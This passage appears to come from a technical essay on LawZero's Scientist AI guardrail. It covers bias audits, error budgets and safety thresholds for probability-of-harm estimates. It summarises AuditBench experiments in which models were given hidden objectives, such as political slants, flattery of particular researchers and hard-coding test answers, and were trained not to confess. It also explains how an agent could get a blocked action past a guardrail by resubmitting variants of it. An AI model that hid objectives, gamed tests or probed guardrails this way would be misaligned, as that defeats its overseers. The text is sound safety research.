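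Bengio and colleagues assume a neutral prior and do not consider deliberate slanting of the data. They think it would be difficult to choose data that makes the posterior cause a particular effect, and very unlikely that such data would arise by accident. That is plausible for an elaborate effect, but the hospital reports show that ordinary record-keeping habits can hide a simple harm.

After Bengio's 2025 talk, an audience member asked about poisoned data. Bengio pointed to contextualisation, under which a planted falsehood would mainly be evidence about its source. The 2026 paper describes this as partial protection, because an attacker might corrupt the training data systematically or attack the software that labels the records.

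An auditor can't find a bias in Pn by comparing the system with Pn. Instead, the auditor can retrain small versions of the system with theories written in a different language, or without one large source of data. If the probabilities of one harm rise or fall together each time, the auditor has found what they depend on. The auditor still needs outside evidence to decide which version is right.

### Objections to the idea of a predictor without goals

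Some objections concern the wider aim of separating prediction from action. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a player once somebody always plays its top-rated move. On this view, the word "predictor" describes how people use a system and doesn't guarantee anything about its effects. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around the Predictor can pursue goals. They want those goals written in readable code outside the network, and they claim safety only for the Predictor.

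Training for accuracy still differs from training on outcomes, because it selects answers for being true rather than for what people do with them. But this difference protects users only if the answers are accurate, so the objection depends on the estimator's accuracy.

Performance is another concern. A system that runs experiments and learns from the results may need less computing to reach a given ability, so competitors could overtake one that doesn't. The paper replies that the surrounding code can search databases or run simulations, provided that training scores these steps only by whether they improve the answer to the current question. It also concedes that the safety argument would no longer apply if the Predictor were trained on feedback from its own actions. A developer under commercial pressure might introduce such training gradually.

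Another objection is that a predictor's effects on the world end up in its successor's training data. Bengio and colleagues answer that the current training run gives no reward for influencing future data. That is true of a single run, but people make decisions between runs. If a company keeps the training methods whose predictors customers liked, it selects for consequences, even though the code contains no instruction to do so.

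Audits can cause the same problem. A developer who discards predictors that fail an outcome-sorted audit, and retrains until one passes, is choosing predictors partly by their expected consequences. The requirement, read strictly, forbids this, but the practice can still help. If 1% of runs produce a biased predictor and the audit catches 80% of those, only about 0.2% of the predictors that pass are biased. The benefit shrinks if the developer adjusts the training until predictors pass, because this favours biases the audit can't find. It is better to use a failed audit to look for the cause, and to check the repaired system with questions the developer has never seen.

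### Audits for hidden objectives

An auditor can also look for a bias without choosing an outcome in advance, by questioning the network or examining its internal activations. Researchers test such methods by giving a language model a hidden behaviour and asking investigators to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested such audits on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when users discussed specific laws. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models.

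The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives the success rates with different tools.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
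| Conversation, plus a helper model that prompts the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus openings for the model's own answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

Tools that used the model's activations were less useful than the best prompting tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models whose training had explicitly penalised confessions. In the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then been trained with that penalty, audits succeeded 22.2% of the time on average across all tools, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

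A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a system has no hidden bias. Suppose an auditor puts the chance of a hidden bias at 10% before the audit. If the audit would find such a bias 58% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it would find the bias only 22.2% of the time, the chance falls only to 8%. Both results assume that an audit never reports a bias that isn't there. A real auditor with ten guesses would also have to work out which of them, if any, was right.

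#### Finding the right hypothesis

Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was easier than thinking of one. In one case, a model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The investigator had a tool that breaks activations into recognisable features, and its output included features for the input and output formats of programming contests. But the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code, and failed to find the cheating.

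The tools helped most when their output suggested what to look for. Through conversation alone, the investigator found the scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 audits of one model. With the feature tool, whose output pointed towards regulation and government, the investigator found it in eight of 16. Another behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this through conversation. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic. With that tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

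An auditor could combine the two approaches by using internal tools and unusual prompts to find candidate outcomes, then running a stratified audit to test whether the likelihood errors favour them. A wrong candidate only adds some recalculations. The Anthropic example also shows that a bias may depend on who is asking, so the auditor should vary the stated user and setting as well as the outcome.

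The results may not apply to a Scientist AI's estimator. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour deliberately through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a bias that develops gradually. Their main results come from one base model, and they expect more capable investigators to use the tools better. The models were also chatbots, whose behaviours show up in their text. An estimator returns only a probability, so several of the best tools would not work on it without changes, because they rely on the model producing revealing text.

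A developer could test whether an audit finds such a bias by planting one in a small estimator. One team could train the estimator so that, in one query out of 1,000, it divides the likelihood of theories that predict a chosen outcome by eight. A separate team would get the estimator, the training data and a limited number of recalculations, but would not be told the outcome. Some of the estimators should have no planted bias, so that the experiment also measures false alarms. The share of planted biases that the second team finds would show how much confidence to place in a clean audit of a real estimator, at least for biases of a similar kind.

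## Setting a safety threshold when several errors add up

Each of these tests produces a separate result, but a guardrail has to make one decision, whether to allow or block an action. To use the results in that decision, an assessor can convert each one into an upper bound on how much too low the reported probability of harm might be.

### LawZero's margin rule

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give a rule that covers the distance between the Predictor and the exact posterior. Suppose the Predictor's answer Q is always within δ of the exact posterior's answer. To keep the exact posterior's probability of harm below a threshold t, it is then enough to require

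Q < t − δ

With t = 0.10 and δ = 0.04, the guardrail would allow only actions with a reported probability of harm below 0.06. If the assumption has a small probability β of failing, the paper's conclusion still holds with probability greater than 1 − β.

δ is hard to find. According to the paper, it should shrink with more computing, but the paper gives no way to calculate it. As future work, the paper suggests a separate estimator of the error in the guardrail's risk estimates, so that the threshold can tighten where errors are likely to be large. It also notes that "the exact posterior puts this probability below 0.10" is a mathematical statement, either true or false, so a user could ask the Predictor how probable it is. But a network trained on the same data may miss the same hazards, so measuring δ against independently calculated likelihoods gives better evidence.

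### An error budget

Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and the system reports a probability of harm of 0.05. The consistency check limits the sampler's error to 0.01, and recalculated likelihoods limit the estimator's error to 0.03. The assessor adds these two limits because, in the worst case, the errors have the same sign.

| Source of error | Limit on the error | Highest possible probability of harm |
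|---|---|---|
| None (the reported value) | | 0.05 |
| Sampler | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Estimator | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Gap between the exact posterior and the world | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The first two errors give δ = 0.04, so the probability of harm under the exact posterior is at most 0.09. A further gap of 0.02 between the posterior and the world raises that bound to 0.11, which exceeds the threshold. The action may still be safe, but the assessor can no longer guarantee it, so the guardrail should block the action. To leave room for all three errors, the reported value would have to be 0.04 or less.

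An assessor can't count the gap between the exact posterior and the world as zero just because nobody has measured it. Without that measurement, the error budget supports a claim only about the exact posterior.

The limits are also uncertain. If each of the three holds with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. Having 95% confidence in the total requires about 98.3% confidence in each limit.

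When outcomes are known, the assessor can measure the total error directly, which is often better than adding up worst cases. Suppose 1,000 similar updates each had a reported probability near 0.05, and 60 of them caused outages. If the cases are independent, the assessor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.07, which is within the threshold. There are seldom enough cases to do this for rare harms.

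#### When the margin is larger than the threshold

In the hospital example with three theories, the system reported 0.067, while the exact posterior gave 0.183. A margin that covered the difference of 0.117 would be larger than the threshold of 0.10. Subtracting it would make the threshold negative, and since no probability is below zero, the guardrail would block every action. The developer would have to correct the estimator instead.

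A fixed margin is also useless for rare harms, because a δ of 0.01 is far larger than a threshold of one in a million. A limit on the ratio of the errors works better. If the estimator's errors on any two likelihoods differ by at most a factor of k, and the probability of harm under each theory is right, then the odds of harm under the exact posterior are at most k times the odds under the estimator's posterior. With k = 8, a reported probability of 0.067 means the exact posterior probability is at most 0.36, so the guardrail blocks the hospital update. An update would need a reported probability below about 0.014 to pass. For the threshold of one in a million, the reported probability must be below one in eight million.

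### Errors confined to rare queries

The margin rule allows larger errors on a share β of queries, and those could be the queries that matter most. The paper's main guarantee against overconfidence, which it calls epistemic caution, has the same weakness. A Predictor fails at level ρ when its answer is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 but the exact posterior's answer is more than ρ away from that same value. With ρ = 0.10, it fails if it gives a probability of harm below 0.05 when the exact posterior gives one above 0.10. Training produces epistemic caution if, for every ρ, the share of queries on which the Predictor fails shrinks towards zero.

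Bengio and colleagues prove this by assuming that the Predictor's answers converge to those of the exact posterior on the queries that come up in use. They acknowledge that the guarantee applies to a distribution of queries, and that after any finite amount of training the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare ones.

Suppose a guardrail must fail on at most 0.1% of a million queries, or 1,000. If only 500 of the queries concern dangerous actions, it could fail on all 500 and still meet that standard. If it reports 0.01 for each dangerous action when the right answer is 0.50, and is exactly right about everything else, its average error is about 0.0002, which would look even more reassuring.

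The problem is worse when an AI agent keeps revising a blocked action. If each version of a dangerous action has an independent 0.1% chance of passing by mistake, an agent that submits 1,000 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) lists such loopholes as an open problem. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal by Bengio and colleagues requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, which should make loopholes harder to find but doesn't remove them.

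An assessor should therefore measure errors on dangerous actions separately. If the guardrail blocks 300 out of 300 actions known to be dangerous, the assessor can be 95% confident that the guardrail misses fewer than about 1% of actions of that kind. The operator can also limit resubmissions. In the example, allowing ten attempts instead of 1,000 reduces the agent's chance of success to 1%.

### Whether the exact posterior is safe enough

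Even a guardrail that used the exact posterior could allow serious harm, because many small risks can add up. LawZero's guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it. The guardrail measures the difference in log-odds, log[p ÷ (1 − p)], and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% is an increase of 0.70 in log-odds.

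The guardrail-adequacy condition requires that, over the whole deployment, a guardrail using the exact posterior raise the log-odds of harm by no more than A_safe compared with withholding every answer. Bengio and colleagues make this a separate assumption because the limit on each answer doesn't imply it. Suppose the limit per answer is 0.05, and the system releases 1,000 answers that each add 0.01. If the increases add up, the total is 10, which raises the probability of a harm from one in a million to about 2%.

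The paper suggests dividing A_safe among the answers. A total of 1 shared among 1,000 answers would allow 0.001 each. The developer would first have to show how the separate increases combine. The Predictor's errors may also add up. Underestimating each increase by 0.005 could hide a total increase of 5 across the 1,000 answers, or a factor of about 150 in the odds.

If the exact posterior fails the adequacy condition, a more accurate Predictor doesn't solve the problem. The bound based on C_bad and R_shell is then also of little help, for the same reason as with a biased estimator.

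### Acting on the worst plausible theory

A guardrail can be more cautious by using the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives, instead of the average. The 2024 paper compares the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the correct theory is in the minority, the average may make a dangerous action look safe. The highest estimate is never below the correct theory's estimate, but using it lets the least credible theory block any action.

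Bengio and colleagues therefore restrict the committee. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep a theory if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail blocks an action if any theory it keeps gives a probability of harm above the threshold. The guarantee requires

α < f × P0(true theory)

where f is an acceptable probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − f, the true probability of harm is then never higher than the highest one among the theories kept, for any action at any time. The observations don't have to be independent.

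The proof relies on the true theory having generated the data. This means the inverse of that theory's posterior probability doesn't rise on average as data arrive, so the chance that the probability ever falls to a twentieth of its prior value is at most 1 in 20. The true theory is therefore unlikely to drop out of the set.

In the hospital example, suppose T2 is true. Its prior is 0.3, so with f = 5%, α must be below 0.015. The mistaken estimator still gives T2 a posterior probability of 0.143, which keeps it in the set. Under T2, the probability of an outage is 0.30, so the guardrail blocks the update even though the average is 0.067. With α just below 0.015, the estimator would have to underrate T2 by a factor of about 88 before the rule dropped it.

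#### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem uses the exact posterior, and the paper leaves the effect of approximation errors as an open problem. If the estimator's errors stay within the factor k used above, dividing α by k restores the guarantee. For k = 8, this lowers α to about 0.0019. The developer must then find theories that the sampler draws very rarely. A theory with a probability of 0.0019 has only a 43% chance of appearing in 300 draws.

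The true theory must also be among the hypotheses and have a positive prior. Nobody knows that prior, so nobody can confirm that α is small enough. With f = 5%, α = 0.001 covers the true theory only if its prior is above 0.02. If the true theory takes 100 bits to state and each bit halves the prior, α would have to be below about 4 × 10^−32. The guardrail would then keep theories that hardly anyone takes seriously, and some of them would predict harm from almost any action.

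The rule gives some protection against misreadings. As long as the records of harm have been correct, the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the set probably contains both, so the guardrail could block a first attempt to tamper with the records. Once the records are wrong, the theory about what was recorded fits the data better.

#### The experiment and the cost in refused actions

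The 2024 paper tested the rule in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten slot-machine arms for up to 25 rounds. Ten hidden bits determine the average payouts, so there are 1,024 theories. If a payout exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the game ends, which makes the most profitable arms the most dangerous. The table gives the results over 10,000 games.

| Guardrail | Result |
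|---|---|
| Uses the true theory | Almost no explosions at strict thresholds, many at 0.10 |
| Averages over the posterior | No explosions at strict thresholds, frequent ones at looser thresholds |
| Worst plausible theory, α near 0 | Few explosions and low payouts, because it rejects almost every action |
| Worst plausible theory, α in the middle | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
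| Worst plausible theory, α near 1 | Rarely rejects an action, frequent explosions |

A threshold on each action can be inadequate even when the guardrail uses the true theory. If the threshold is 0.10 and every action has that probability of causing an explosion, 25 actions will cause at least one explosion 93% of the time.

All 1,024 theories start out equally probable, so a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005, which is at the end of the range where the guardrail rejects nearly everything. With a large α, the rule usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5. The game uses a known formula for the likelihoods, so it doesn't show how well the rule tolerates a learned estimator's mistakes.

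Refusing an action can also cause harm, as when a hospital blocks a security update and leaves its network open to attack. LawZero's guardrail relies on withholding being the safer option, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) warns that a guardrail that stopped every unsafe output could still create risk through what it excludes. It proves that, for a language model able to produce any finite text, a computable guard can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones only if an algorithm can decide which outputs violate the policy.

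### What an assessor may write

The table uses the numbers from the error budget. Each statement assumes the assessor also has the evidence in the rows above it, except the last two, which concern additional safeguards.

| Evidence | Statement it supports |
|---|---|
| A passed consistency check | "By the estimator's own scores, the probability of harm is at most 0.06. We don't know whether those scores are right." |
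| Independently calculated likelihoods | "Given this prior, these data and these hypotheses, the probability of harm is at most 0.09." |
| Cases that fool careful people | "In cases like those we tested, the system's answers are about harm itself, not about whether people would report it." |
| An audit sorted by outcome | "We found no sign that the estimator underrates theories predicting this harm by more than a factor of two." |
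| Resolved outcomes | "For actions like those in the record, the probability of harm is at most 0.11. We can't say that it is below 0.10." |
| A check of every theory above the cut-off α | "If one of these theories is true, the probability of harm is at most the highest value that any of them gives." |
| An analysis of the whole deployment | "Over 1,000 answers, the guardrail keeps the total increase in risk within A_safe, if the increases combine as we assumed." |

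An assessor who has no resolved outcomes should replace the fifth statement with "We make no claim about how often this harm will happen." If the errors were measured only as averages over ordinary queries, assessors should note this in every statement, because the action under review may not be ordinary.

When the evidence doesn't support the claim a decision depends on, the operator can block the action or reduce the damage it could do. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining a Scientist AI's predictions with independent verification and operational controls. The hospital could install the update on an isolated copy first and keep a tested backup, which would limit the harm even if the estimate of 0.05 were badly wrong.
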